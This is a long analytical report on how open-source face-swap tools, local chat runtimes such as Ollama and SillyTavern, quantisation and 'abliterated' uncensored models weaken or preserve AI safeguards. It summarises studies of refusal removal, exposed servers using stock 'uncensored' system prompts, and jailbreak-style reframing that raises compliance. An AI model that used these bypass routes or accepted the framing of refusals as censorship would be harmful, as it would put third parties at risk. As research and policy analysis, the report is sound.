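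Other people have worked to keep the filter. The *FaceFusion Mobile model sets* are versions of FaceFusion's models converted to run on phones. Their developer runs the content checker on the phone's main processor because the converted checker made mistakes and "errs toward allowing" when run through Vulkan, a common interface to graphics chips and the obvious way to speed up the models on some phones. A less careful conversion would have unintentionally weakened the filter, much as AI Horde lost its filter while moving to new software.

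### The models InsightFace kept back

FaceFusion's users asked for a sharper model because a face of 128 by 128 pixels looks blurred in a high-resolution video. The maintainers replied that InsightFace had decided, for ethical reasons, not to release its higher-resolution models.

InsightFace offers sharper swaps through its own products. Its model inswapper-512-live produces faces of 512 by 512 pixels, which is 16 times as many pixels as a 128-by-128 face, according to the page *inswapper 512 live*. The company released the model in an iPhone app in August 2025 and a Mac app in November, according to *inswapper-512-live* on deepinsight, its GitHub account. Customers can also apply for access to other closed models, and InsightFace says it reviews the intended use before granting any face-swapping licence or online access.

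Ethics may not be InsightFace's only reason for withholding model weights. It sells access to its "proprietary high-accuracy" models, which would be worth less if anyone could download equivalents. Withholding the weights has the same effect on safeguards whatever the reason, because developers who fork roop can remove its check, but no fork of roop or FaceFusion can include weights that InsightFace never published.

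Other developers have tried to match InsightFace's withheld model. FaceFusion has a "pixel boost" option, which runs a small model several times on interleaved parts of a larger face and combines the results. FaceFusion's *models-3.3.0* files include swap models that work at 256 by 256 pixels, a quarter of the withheld model's pixel count. Another group has been building ReSwapper, an alternative to InsightFace's model. Gourieff added it to ReActor and called it a good step, but noted that the InsightFace original still produced the best likeness. Keeping weights private forces competitors to train their own models, which takes far more work than deleting a filter, but it does not stop them permanently.

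InsightFace could not do the same for the 128-pixel model, because people already had it. The licence allows only non-commercial research. RunDiffusion, a paid service for running image tools, therefore stopped supplying the model, but its customers can still upload their own copies.

### Do forks make a filter pointless?

Developers were arguing about whether to restrict deepfake software before roop existed. Widder and colleagues interviewed eleven people from an earlier open-source deepfake project, whose leaders had considered a pornography filter and a watermark and decided against both. Many interviewees saw "no point" in a restriction that anyone could remove from public code. One leader worried that a filter would push people to a fork without the project's ethical guidelines or moderators. A participant who disagreed thought a restriction would stop many people, though not good programmers,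 because those who want to make abusive pornography mostly care about the result and not about how the software works. Eleven interviews cannot show how many people a restriction would stop, but the history of roop provides some evidence.

Deep-Live-Cam offers only limited support for the leader. It had 98,186 stars in November 2026, more than three times as many as roop had in May 2025, and its filter is optional. But its main attraction is live video, so its popularity is weak evidence of how many people wanted to avoid a filter. Stars also measure how many people bookmarked a project, not how many use it.

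The number of forks is even less informative. GitHub counts every copy, including those programmers make as backups or to test a fix. The two small roop forks with Sangwan's closing notices also kept the disclaimer, and one mainly adds notes on running the program on Intel hardware. Some of roop's 6,742 forks dropped the check, but the total doesn't show how many are uncensored rivals.

Whether a user gets the filter depends largely on the easiest way to install the program. FaceFusion's README warns that installation takes technical skill and directs people who dislike typing commands to ready-made installers. Product Hunt's *FaceFusion* describes these as a one-time purchase for non-technical users. Those buyers get the official program with its filter and are among the people least able to alter it. ReActor is even easier to install in ComfyUI, where a user can search for it in an add-on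 manager and click a button. Since GitHub blocked the earlier version, the project's instructions lead to the version with a detector. Someone who wants the earlier version has to know it existed, find a copy and work out how to install it.

Removing a check may take only minutes, but the fork's maintainer then has to keep the program working with new graphics cards, operating systems and models. Deep-Live-Cam's code had received 548 changes from 85 people by November 2026, and its users had filed 1,054 bug reports and requests. Someone who maintains a fork just to leave out a filter has to keep merging the original project's improvements or let the fork fall behind. Gourieff closed the desktop program's installation queries because there were too many to handle. A maintainer may also lose the fork's hosting, as happened with ReActor.

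But these burdens fall mainly on one person, and a user who finds a well-kept fork avoids almost all of them. The main one left is the risk of running a stranger's program. Widder and colleagues interviewed someone who recalled a closed-source face-swap app whose author had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in it to earn money using the victims' computers.

A filter therefore still has some use even when forks remove it. A default like FaceFusion's probably stops a fair number of people who would try an explicit swap on impulse, though nobody seems to have measured how many. It does little to stop someone willing to spend an evening looking for another version. The leader's worry about driving users away applies mainly to projects whose moderators have some influence over users, and most people who download a face-swap program never speak to its moderators.

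The project that Widder and colleagues studied relied instead on refusing help, and its moderators banned people who asked for advice on making pornography. This had some effect when face swapping took patience and technical knowledge. But Deep-Live-Cam now offers ready-built versions that it calls "perfect for non-technical users", and people who can start a swap in three clicks rarely need to ask for help.

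## Ollama and other programs that run language models locally

Unlike a face-swap model, a chat model can refuse a request if its developer trained it to, so it has a safeguard even when nobody adds a filter. The program that runs the model still affects how well this safeguard works, because it supplies the text around the user's message and often determines which compressed version of the model runs.

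llama.cpp is a free runtime that other local programs build on. Ollama is one of them, and it adds a registry, so a user can download and start a model by typing its name. LM Studio is a desktop program that does similar work through menus. SillyTavern is a front-end for role-play, in which the model writes as a fictional character. It does not run models itself but connects to a runtime or a paid online service.

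### What each program chooses for the user

The defaults in the table come mainly from Ollama's *Modelfile Reference*, SillyTavern's *Configuration File* and Debian's *llama-server*, an August 2026 manual page for llama.cpp's server program. Q4_K_M is a common GGUF format that stores weights in about 4 bits each.

| Setting | llama.cpp's server | Ollama | SillyTavern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | The one in the model file | The one its publisher supplied; without one, the user's text goes in unchanged | Its own, or the model author's if the user allows this and SillyTavern recognises it |
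| System prompt | None of its own | The publisher's, if there is one | An instruction to write the next reply in a fictional chat |
| Quantised file | Q4_K_M, if the Hugging Face page has it | The publisher's choice; Q4_K_M for models from Hugging Face | Left to the runtime |
| Suggested models | Eleven shortcuts, all to models by Google, OpenAI or Alibaba | A public library on its website | Left to the runtime |
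| Network access | Same computer only; no access key | Same computer only | Same computer only, with a list of permitted addresses as a second barrier |
| Filter for chats | No such option | No such field | No such setting |

LM Studio also takes the template from the model file. If the file has none, the program shows a box where the user can enter one, according to LM Studio's *Prompt Template*. The user can then at least see that the template is missing, whereas Ollama by default passes the text unchanged to an imported model that has no template.

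Ollama leaves most of these choices to whoever publishes the model. The publisher writes a short file called a Modelfile, which can set the prompt template, the system prompt, the licence text and a made-up message history for the model to imitate. Only the line naming the base model is required, so a publisher can leave out the licence and the system prompt. Anyone with an account on Ollama's website can publish a model there under their own username.

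Ollama can also run GGUF files directly from Hugging Face, which had about 45,000 public ones when it wrote its instructions. The uploader can add a template and a system prompt as separate files. One of the four models Hugging Face suggests trying is an uncensored variant of Meta's Llama 3.1. Only the word "abliterated" in its name indicates this, and a newcomer is unlikely to understand it. None of llama.cpp's eleven shortcuts is for an uncensored variant.

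### The text that reaches the model

Suppose a company called Alder makes a chat model called Wren. Alder adds a default instruction to Wren's template, to be inserted whenever the software supplies no system prompt: "You are Wren. If a message suggests a medical emergency, tell the user to call an ambulance." A user called Sam types, "My chest feels tight. Which stretches help?"

The next table shows the complete text Wren receives from four set-ups, with the template's markers described in words. In the SillyTavern column, Sam hasn't chosen a character and the runtime underneath applies Wren's own template.

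| Part of the text | Alder's reference code | Ollama, with a generic template | Ollama, with no template | SillyTavern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A system marker, then Alder's instruction | Nothing | Nothing | A system marker, then "Write Assistant's next reply in a fictional chat between Assistant and Sam." |
| Sam's message | A user marker, then "My chest feels tight. Which stretches help?" | The same | The same words without a marker | The same as from Alder's code |
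| Cue to answer | A marker that opens Wren's reply | The same | Nothing | The same as from Alder's code |

The generic template in the second set-up works like the one Ollama's reference page gives for Llama 3.2, which includes a system section only if someone has set a system prompt. Developers commonly write templates in the Jinja language, but Ollama's Modelfiles use Go templates. For a file from Hugging Face, Ollama compares the template in the file with a list of common templates and uses the match. Alder's extra instruction could easily disappear at this step, because a template shared by many models is unlikely to contain it.

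In the third set-up, Wren receives only Sam's words. Ollama warns that this suits models that just continue a text but leaves out markers that chat models need. Wren might answer Sam or continue writing Sam's message.

SillyTavern supplies its own system prompt, so Wren's template does not insert Alder's. SillyTavern's prompt uses the default wording in its *Prompts*, with the names filled in, which makes sense for a program whose users mostly want fiction. But in this example, the prompt describes a person with chest pain as part of a story.

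SillyTavern can also build the whole text itself. It then uses the model author's template only if the user has switched on "Derive templates" and the runtime is llama.cpp or KoboldCpp, a similar program. According to SillyTavern's *Advanced Formatting*, SillyTavern compares a hash of the template (a short code calculated from its text) with the hashes of known templates. Even a small edit changes the hash, so if Alder added a safety instruction to Wren's template, SillyTavern would not recognise it until its maintainers added the new version to their list.

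Nobody in this example meant to remove a safeguard. Wren might still recommend an ambulance in every case, since its training affects its behavior more than one line of text does. A developer who wants the model to follow an instruction for every user should still train it to do so without being told, because other people's software may drop the instruction.

The system prompt can also add a safeguard that the developer left out. One of SillyTavern's sample prompts is for users aged 13 to 17 and asks for age-appropriate replies. According to SillyTavern's guide, changing the main prompt has only a limited effect once a conversation has some history, because the model also imitates the earlier messages. A character card, which is a set of prompts that defines a character, can replace the main prompt when the "Prefer Char. Prompt" setting is on. People share these cards online, so a card's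 author may replace the instruction for teenagers without knowing it was there.

### Templates, quantisation and refusals

A wrong template can disable a safety instruction that is still in the text. The documentation for mistral.rs, another runtime, lists typical symptoms, including the model ignoring the system prompt or treating it as part of the user's message. The output stays coherent, so a user may not notice the problem. These troubleshooting notes include no figures for how often this happens or how many more harmful requests a model then answers.

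Safety researchers treat the system prompt as part of the test. *Q-resafe* (2025), which presents a method for measuring and repairing safety in quantised models, first tested models with system prompts meant to produce safe answers. Other tests used a prompt that told the model always to carry out the user's instructions. A good score with a protective prompt is weaker evidence of how safe the same model is in Ollama, where there may be no system prompt.

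There is more evidence on quantisation, but it is mixed. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) tested six models from four families. It covered seven levels of GGUF compression and 11 files made with AWQ or GPTQ, two other methods of storing weights in 4 bits. It measured each version's quality with ordinary questions and its safety with tests that included AdvBench, a list of harmful requests a model should refuse.

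In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ files, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of answers held up. The smallest Llama 3.2 model, with about a billion parameters, lost 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. Its main quality score rose by more than eight points both times, so someone who checked only quality would have thought the compressed versions were better than the original.

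*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found much smaller effects with the same two methods. On a set of harmful English prompts, the share of safe answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83.3% to 80.6% with AWQ and to 78.7% with GPTQ. The standard deviations were about three points, so the drop with AWQ may be due to chance. Gemma 7B's share rose slightly after compression, from 92.9% to 93.7% with AWQ and to 93.4% with GPTQ.

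Model size may explain some of the disagreement, since the largest losses were in very small models. It can't explain all of it, because Mistral 7B also refused less often while its quality held. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which reviews earlier work, concludes that quantisation usually weakens safety but sometimes makes a model refuse more, and that moderate 4-bit compression has in some cases preserved or improved trustworthiness.

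Most people who use Ollama or llama.cpp do not use AWQ or GPTQ. The most useful result for them comes from Kadadekar (2026), cited in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026). AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF files with only 2 or 3 bits per weight changed refusal rates by up to 57 percentage points, but no Q4_K_M file changed them by more than 3.

This is reassuring about the default, though it rests on one study. It is also unclear whether quantisation harms safety more than other changes to the weights would. Storing weights in fewer bits shifts each one slightly, and any change might make some refusals disappear. A fair test would compare a quantised model with one whose weights had shifted by the same amount for another reason. According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, none of the earlier studies made this comparison.

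Redistributors should run a refusal test on each compressed file, especially if the model is very small or quantised below 4 bits. Ollama does not quantise GGUF files on import, so the person who prepared the file is in the best position to test it.

### Filter models that run beside the chat model

Some developers publish language models made only to check text for other models. Meta's Llama Guard labels a prompt or answer safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, gives the category of harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy along with the text and determines whether the text breaks it. A children's homework app and a crime writer's assistant could therefore use it with different policies.

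Like any outside filter, both models run only when a program calls them. None of the three programs in the first table calls either one by default, and no other popular front-end for local chat appears to.

Memory is a likely reason. Wren takes up about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and a filter model of the same size would take another 4. According to Ollama's FAQ, the program can keep several models loaded if they fit in memory. If they don't, new requests wait until it can unload an idle model. On a small laptop, Ollama might have to load the filter to check the user's message, swap it for Wren to write the answer, and then load the filter again to check that answer. Ollama also couldn't show the answer word by word if the filter had to check all of it first.

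SillyTavern's default settings suggest that a lighter check would be feasible, since they let the program automatically download small models for extra features, including one that sorts text by emotion. A safety classifier of similar size would miss more than Llama Guard would, but it would fit on almost any computer that can run a chat model. SillyTavern has one default that restricts content, which applies to images. When the program uses Google's image generator, it requests pictures of adults only.

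### Ollama servers open to the internet

Filters and system prompts matter more when strangers can use the model. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer, but many people have changed that setting. *Silent Brothers*, a study published in January 2026, counted servers that anyone on the internet could reach. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, did the study with Censys, which scans the internet for exposed machines.

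Over 293 days, the researchers recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries. Far fewer servers were open at any one time. The scans found 36% of the servers only once, while about 23,000 kept reappearing and accounted for roughly three-quarters of the observations.

Other counts differ widely. In an earlier study, *Ollama Drama*, Censys found 10,600 servers and sent each two harmless questions, about its purpose and its prompt. About 1,500 answered at least one. NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, cites an estimate of roughly 300,000 by the security company Cyera. A single count of confirmed servers and a total built up over 293 days measure different things, so these figures can't be compared to measure growth.

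SentinelLABS also found Q4_K_M on 48% of the servers, and 4-bit formats made up 72% of all the quantisations it saw. Q4_K_M, the default in llama.cpp and on Hugging Face, was therefore also the most common choice, although people may pick it simply because it fits their hardware. Almost half of the servers advertised tool calling, which lets a model run functions in other software as well as write text.

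At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, used standard "uncensored" system prompts that told the model to drop its limits. The repeated wording suggests that the owners copied their prompts from a common source. The true number of such servers is higher, because the researchers could read only the prompts that servers revealed. The count also leaves out servers that run an uncensored variant of a model, which needs no such prompt. However, these prompts do not always work, and the researchers did not report how the models responded to harmful requests.

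In a news story republished by LexisNexis, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne described some uses of this computing capacity as "obviously criminal". The scans show what the servers could do and how their owners had configured them, but not what people asked the models to do. They also show that a stranger could use many of these models without a password, at the owner's expense and with nobody watching for misuse. An online provider that discovered a spam campaign could close the account, but SentinelLABS could not classify the type of network behind almost a fifth of the servers.

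Server owners are also at risk. In May 2026, Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama that let outsiders read a server's memory, including system prompts, access keys and other users' conversations. NewMaxx notes that a fixed version had been available since February, but servers without it remained vulnerable.

### Is a runtime a neutral tool?

The maintainers of these programs do not appear to have published a detailed defence of leaving out filters. The obvious defence is that a runtime is a neutral tool, like a video player, and that users should choose what to run on it. SillyTavern's FAQ comes closest to stating a view. Among the drawbacks of paid online models, it lists that they are "often censored" and refuse certain subjects.

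llama.cpp and LM Studio use the chat template that came with the model, so a safeguard in that template reaches the user intact. Neither program retrains the model to refuse less. A person who chats alone with a local model is usually the only one who sees its answers.

But the same maintainers do make protective choices when the danger is to the user's own computer. llama.cpp comes with experimental tools that let a model read files and run commands. They are off by default, and the manual warns against enabling them in untrusted environments. After a user opens SillyTavern to the network, its second barrier still blocks other computers unless the user adds their addresses or turns the barrier off. These defaults restrict what a program does until the user decides otherwise, and a default filter would do no more than that.

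Maintainers probably treat network security and content filtering differently because of who gets hurt. Users complain if their files leak, but the target of a harassing message written with a local model has no connection to the project. A filter also interrupts legitimate work whenever it blocks a request by mistake, while a closed network port rarely bothers someone working on one computer.

It seems reasonable not to impose a large filter model on every private user, but several smaller changes would barely inconvenience them. Ollama could warn a user when a chat model has no template or when a substitute template omits the developer's default instruction. Hugging Face could label the uncensored variant among its suggestions. Programs could also require a password before accepting connections from the internet, which would protect both the owner and everyone else.

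Besides running models locally, Ollama offers models that run on its own servers through the same program. Users who want only local models can turn this feature off. For the models on its servers, Ollama is an online provider and could filter requests as other online providers can. It promises not to store or log what users write, which protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to investigate.

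Ollama can also change its program after people have installed it, which Alder cannot do with Wren. On Windows and macOS, the program automatically downloads new versions and installs them when the user restarts it, so a better default could reach many home users within weeks. On Linux, which most servers use, someone has to run the installer again to update the program.

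## Uncensored language models and the people who repackage them

Someone with a copy of a chat model's weights can remove most of its tendency to refuse requests. In 2023 Eric Hartford, a software engineer, did this to WizardLM, a chat model from researchers at Microsoft. He published the result on Hugging Face as WizardLM-Uncensored, in versions of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and defended the decision in an essay, *Uncensored Models*.

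Many open chat models of the time were trained on ChatGPT's answers. Hartford believed they had therefore inherited OpenAI's judgement about what to refuse, along with a liberal American outlook, and that every religious or political group deserved a model of its own. Hartford also thought that refusals got in the way of legitimate uses, such as a novelist writing a villain who commits murder or a curious person asking how a bomb works without wanting to build one. Hartford compared a model to a toaster, which toasts whenever its owner wants, and saw no reason why a model on a private computer should argue with its owner.

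Hartford's essay calls refusals "unarguably a good thing" for popular chatbots that anyone can reach through a website. The Hugging Face page for *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored* warns users that publishing the model's output is the same as publishing their own words.

The essay also argues that people who want to add their own safeguards need a model without any to build on. *WizardLM 13B Uncensored*, a copy of the page under Hartford's later account, gives this as the purpose of the release. The argument only works if somebody adds the safeguards. But the earlier page listed one further-trained version of the model and seven quantised ones, so most of the people who republished it had only made it smaller.

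Hartford also published a reply by an AI model, *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. The reply rejects the toaster comparison because AI can affect society far more widely than a toaster can and therefore needs some form of accountability. A reader of the original essay asked how Hartford could identify bias, and whether the new model would just be biased in another direction.

The toaster argument is strongest for someone who modifies a model and keeps it at home. Hartford released the model to everyone, including people who might use it against others, and his essay includes little separate defence of releasing it.

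Some Hugging Face users objected to the model. A user's activity page on the site shows that one opened a report headed "Legal issue(s)" on the page for the 7-billion-parameter version, and another started a discussion of the 13-billion-parameter version titled "THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL". Hartford's supporters on Reddit alleged that a critic was harassing Hartford and trying to get the model removed and Hartford fired from Microsoft. *LLM Finetuning* reproduces the title of the thread that made this allegation, but the critic's side does not survive.

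Hartford later made the Dolphin family of models. For *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*, a 404 Media reporter asked ChatGPT, a Dolphin model and WizardLM-7B-Uncensored for a plan to round up all the Jews in the United States. ChatGPT declined. Dolphin first explained what was wrong with the question, then offered some ideas when the reporter pressed it. WizardLM-7B-Uncensored gave suggestions. One question is a very small test, but it shows that models labeled "uncensored" can behave differently from one another.

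An account called TheBloke was an early redistributor of WizardLM-Uncensored. It published a compressed version, *Wizardlm 7B Uncensored*, and credited a grant from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz with supporting its work. The compressed version let many more people run a model without refusals, though TheBloke had not removed any itself.

### Originals and copies

In September 2026, the AI security company 10a Labs published *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026), a study of the people who make and repackage these models. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything from 15 accounts they already knew to be prolific. This gave them 17,727 repositories, the pages where Hugging Face stores the files of a model or dataset.

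OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the repositories and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 mergers of several models and 178 datasets that GPT-5 classed as malicious. All dated from January 2024 to early March 2026.

The number of copies per original follows from these totals:

8,164 ÷ 3,471 ≈ 2.4

The number of copies per original varies widely. One producer, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, and other accounts made about 1,800 copies of them, or more than nine each. Without huihui-ai, the average falls to about 1.9. 10a Labs does not report how many originals had no copies, and there may be many.

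Three accounts published 52% of the copies:

| Account | Compressed copies | Share of all copies | Uncensored share of the account's output | How it chooses models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 36% | 80% | Takes public requests |
| Triangle104 | 936 | 11% | 74% | Looks for words such as "uncensored" in a model's name or description |
| RichardErkhov | 364 | 4% | 6% | Converts models in bulk |

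RichardErkhov claims to belong to "Team mradermacher", so a single team may be responsible for 40% of the copies. RichardErkhov has converted more than 26,000 models, and the uncensored ones appear to be incidental, whereas Triangle104 sought them out. Both kinds of redistributor make it easier to run a model without safeguards, although RichardErkhov may never have thought about safeguards.

Removing refusals is much less concentrated. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published only one uncensored model. Most leave compression to others, and only 24% also redistribute models. The researchers saw no sign that producers and redistributors coordinate. A producer uploads a model, and a redistributor finds it or gets a request for it. The study may overstate the share of activity from a few accounts, because the researchers collected the full output of 15 prolific accounts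 but relied on search terms to find the rest.

### Why copies outlast the original

Suppose someone publishes an uncensored variant of Wren, the invented chat model, and two redistributors each compress it into a GGUF file. Each file contains a complete set of weights, so both still work if Hugging Face removes the variant's page, and people can still download them. The removal does take away the full-precision weights, which are the best starting point for further changes, but most people with a laptop want the smaller files.

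The redistributor Triangle104's profile and models vanished from Hugging Face some time after 10a Labs collected the data for its study. The study doesn't give a reason. It says that the account's 936 copies persist elsewhere as further copies, but it doesn't report a search for them or say how many survive. Some probably do, since other accounts had often compressed the same originals, and people who had already downloaded Triangle104's files could keep using or reposting them.

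Microsoft had a similar problem in 2024 with its own release, WizardLM 2. Its researchers withdrew the model a few hours after publishing it because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model by then, and they re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

10a Labs concludes that removing original models does little to reduce supply, and that action against a few redistributors would affect more of it. The second claim is true at first, because removing mradermacher's uncensored models would eliminate 36% of the known copies. But quantisation is routine work that mradermacher has partly automated, and another account could compress the same originals again. For a lasting effect, a host would have to remove both the originals and the copies, and recognise them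 when someone uploaded them under new names.

### Apps use the models that are easiest to install

10a Labs also searched GitHub for apps that use or recommend an uncensored model, and narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643. The categories in the table overlap, and some of the numbers are approximate because they were calculated from the published percentages.

| Finding | Share of apps | Number |
|---|---|---|
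| Names Ollama in its introductory page | 43% | about 706 |
| Is a general uncensored chatbot | 37% | about 608 |
| Uses a Dolphin model | 30% | 499 |
| Classed as explicitly malicious | 25% | 411 |
| Points to a direct download from Hugging Face | 14% | about 230 |

Hartford's Dolphin is one family among thousands of uncensored models, yet almost a third of the apps use it. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama, whose public library includes Dolphin, so a developer can add it with one command. A model available only as full-size files on Hugging Face takes more work, because someone has to choose a format, compress the model and perhaps fix its chat template. The people who run Ollama's library therefore have more influence over which uncensored model an app uses than most of the people who make such models.

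The timing also suggests that easy installation mattered more than the number of models. In mid-2024, developers published about 30 of these apps a month. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, and by late that year they were publishing between 140 and 188 a month. The large increase in uncensored models came later, starting in November. If the apps had depended on the supply of models, they should have multiplied after the models did.

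This evidence has some gaps. Coding assistants also improved in 2025 and made every kind of app easier to write. Ordinary local chat programs often name Ollama too, and 10a Labs did not count them for comparison. Its data end about four months after the number of models took off, which may be too soon to see the apps that developers built with them. Ease of installation still seems the best explanation for Dolphin's lead, since a developer who needs one uncensored model gains little from having 3,000 others.

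The figure for malicious apps covers those designed for hacking, fraud or malware, and also those whose content "specifically exploits" the lack of safeguards, which is a much vaguer test. The other 75% count as "ambiguous", and the study has no category for harmless apps. About 16% of all apps process documents, and some of their developers may only have wanted a model that wouldn't refuse to summarise a crime report.

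Few of the apps seem to have reached many people. Together they had about 11,600 GitHub stars, an average of seven each, and the 109 apps built on huihui-ai's models had more than a third of the total. But some apps reach people who would never install a program from GitHub. At least 110 of the repositories mention Telegram, where a user can talk to an uncensored model in an ordinary chat window.

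### Companies that sell uncensored models

Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, including well-known closed ones. It commissioned Hartford to make an uncensored version of a model from the French company Mistral, and reported that this version refused 2.2% of the requests in its test. Venice then released the weights. Community redistributors, among them mradermacher and Triangle104, published 73 compressed copies, according to 10a Labs. On GitHub, 77 repositories use either this model or Venice's online service.

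Venice can still filter or withdraw the model on its own servers, but not the copies that people download. It charges as little as 20 cents per million tokens (word fragments) of input to its own uncensored models, so customers are partly paying for the convenience of not running one at home.

A competing start-up, Abliteration AI, also makes money from models without refusals. According to heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026), the company's service helps security teams but creates new opportunities for misuse. Abliteration AI takes its name from the "abliterated" label on many uncensored variants.

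### The rise after November 2025

Removing refusals used to require a good understanding of how models work. In late 2025, a developer named Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that automates the job. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. Producers published about 89 originals a month before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Over those four and a half months, the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

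Heretic probably does not account for the whole increase. People used it to make 54% of the new originals in early 2026, which leaves about 155 a month from other methods, well above the earlier total of 89. Some of those may be unlabeled Heretic models, because 21% of all originals in the study had no information about how they were made. About half of Heretic's users published more than one model, compared with at most 31% of people who used further training.

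Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Weidmann also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

The base models have changed too. In early 2024, Chinese models were the base for 1% of the new repositories whose origin 10a Labs could trace. Since spring 2025 their share has stayed near half, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen family. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's wide availability. The redistributors compress both Chinese and Western models.

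### Why the counts differ

A year before 10a Labs, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. Journalists have given other totals. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, counted more than 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found over 6,500 in July under several labels.

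| Source | Count | What it includes | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Text-generating models that matched certain words, both originals and copies | Up to 9 September 2025 |
| 10a Labs | 3,471 | Originals only | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 | Originals, copies, mergers and datasets | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Michigan Public | Over 6,000 | Models listed as abliterated | May 2026 |
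| Stokel-Walker | Over 6,500 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic | July 2026 |

The count of 8,608 uncensored models includes compressed copies, so it is better compared with 12,360 than with 3,471, although the dates still differ. The gap between 8,608 and 3,471 therefore doesn't show that the number of uncensored models fell by more than half.

The searches also looked for different things. Sokhansanj included words such as "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", and used automatic rules to exclude image generators and other kinds of model. Those rules did not check whether anyone had removed refusals, so a model trained to write dialogue for a fantasy game could be counted. 10a Labs had GPT-5 judge this, but no person checked a sample of its decisions, and the company did not measure how many uncensored models it missed or how many ordinary ones it included. The company also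 left out private repositories and the Chinese hosts ModelScope and Gitee. A third group, which 10a Labs cites, used machine learning to look for models that resembled a small set of known examples and found 11,000.

None of these totals measures how many people use the models. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads, but a person who runs a model on a new rented server each week may download it each time. One ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads. Five accounts were responsible for 60.6% of downloads of uncensored models, and mradermacher alone for 21.5%.

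Sokhansanj's download figures also cast doubt on the importance of compressed copies. Repositories with signs of quantisation made up 47.5% of the total but only 10.1% of downloads. This is hard to reconcile with mradermacher's share, since that account publishes mostly compressed files. Sokhansanj treated models without a quantisation label as full-precision, so the 10.1% is probably too low. Even a corrected figure might show that people download originals more often than the number of copies suggests.

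### How often the modified models comply

Sokhansanj also tested whether the models' labels were accurate. An AI model drafted unsafe requests about subjects such as election disinformation and crime, and Sokhansanj edited them. The 20 modified models complied with 74.1% of the requests on average, and five unmodified models with 18.8%. Size made little difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

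Another AI model graded the answers and counted vague ones as compliance, so the 74.1% compliance rate includes some replies that would have been of little use. The modified models did not comply with about a quarter of the requests. Some may have kept part of their safety training, and Sokhansanj chose models because they appeared to be modified, so a few may never have lost it.

Later tests of individual models found fewer refusals. In September 2026, Anthropic made its own modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The original had scored about 90% on three public tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The modified version scored 3%, 2% and 12%, and its abilities were largely intact, according to *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026). *Guardrails Under Test* reports that two models without safety training complied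 with 89% and 100% of requests in tests by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works on extremist use of technology.

### The dispute over removing refusals

Weidmann calls the refusals that AI companies build into their models "censorship". Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that removing them only "turns a model into an answering machine".

There is some evidence that removing a model's refusals also affects its choices on matters unrelated to safety. Fafuła (2026) found this effect in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, which compared how models handled 21,600 decisions under uncertainty. Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 kept its abilities does not contradict this, because a model can become more or less cautious and still solve problems as well as before. A company that wants an uncensored model to help with security research should therefore test it as if it were a new model.

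Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a US research centre on terrorism, has a different objection. He told Michigan Public that some modified models go beyond answering questions: they praise a plan to build a bomb and encourage the user to continue. He worries most about isolated people who talk to nobody else. NCITE demonstrated such models to members of Congress in April 2026. One of them, Andy Ogles, afterwards described the software as available on "kind of the black market". WYSU (2026) corrected this in its version of the NPR report, noting that the models are on Hugging Face and GitHub.

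Weidmann also compares AI to a search engine, a tool that criminals will use along with everyone else. Tech Against Terrorism tested the related claim that people could find the same information online. It gave 27 models requests for help with terrorism and compared their responses with the results of equivalent web searches. About a third of the responses gave more help than an ordinary search. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that small improvements and encouragement can also add up over a long conversation. The test did not measure this effect because it asked each question only once.

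But 25 of those 27 models still had their safeguards, and changing the stated purpose of a request from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. The test is therefore stronger evidence that AI can give more help than a search engine, and weaker evidence that uncensored variants are much more dangerous than the originals. Results from the two models without safety training suggest that refusals block many requests, even if a person with a plausible story can often get around them.

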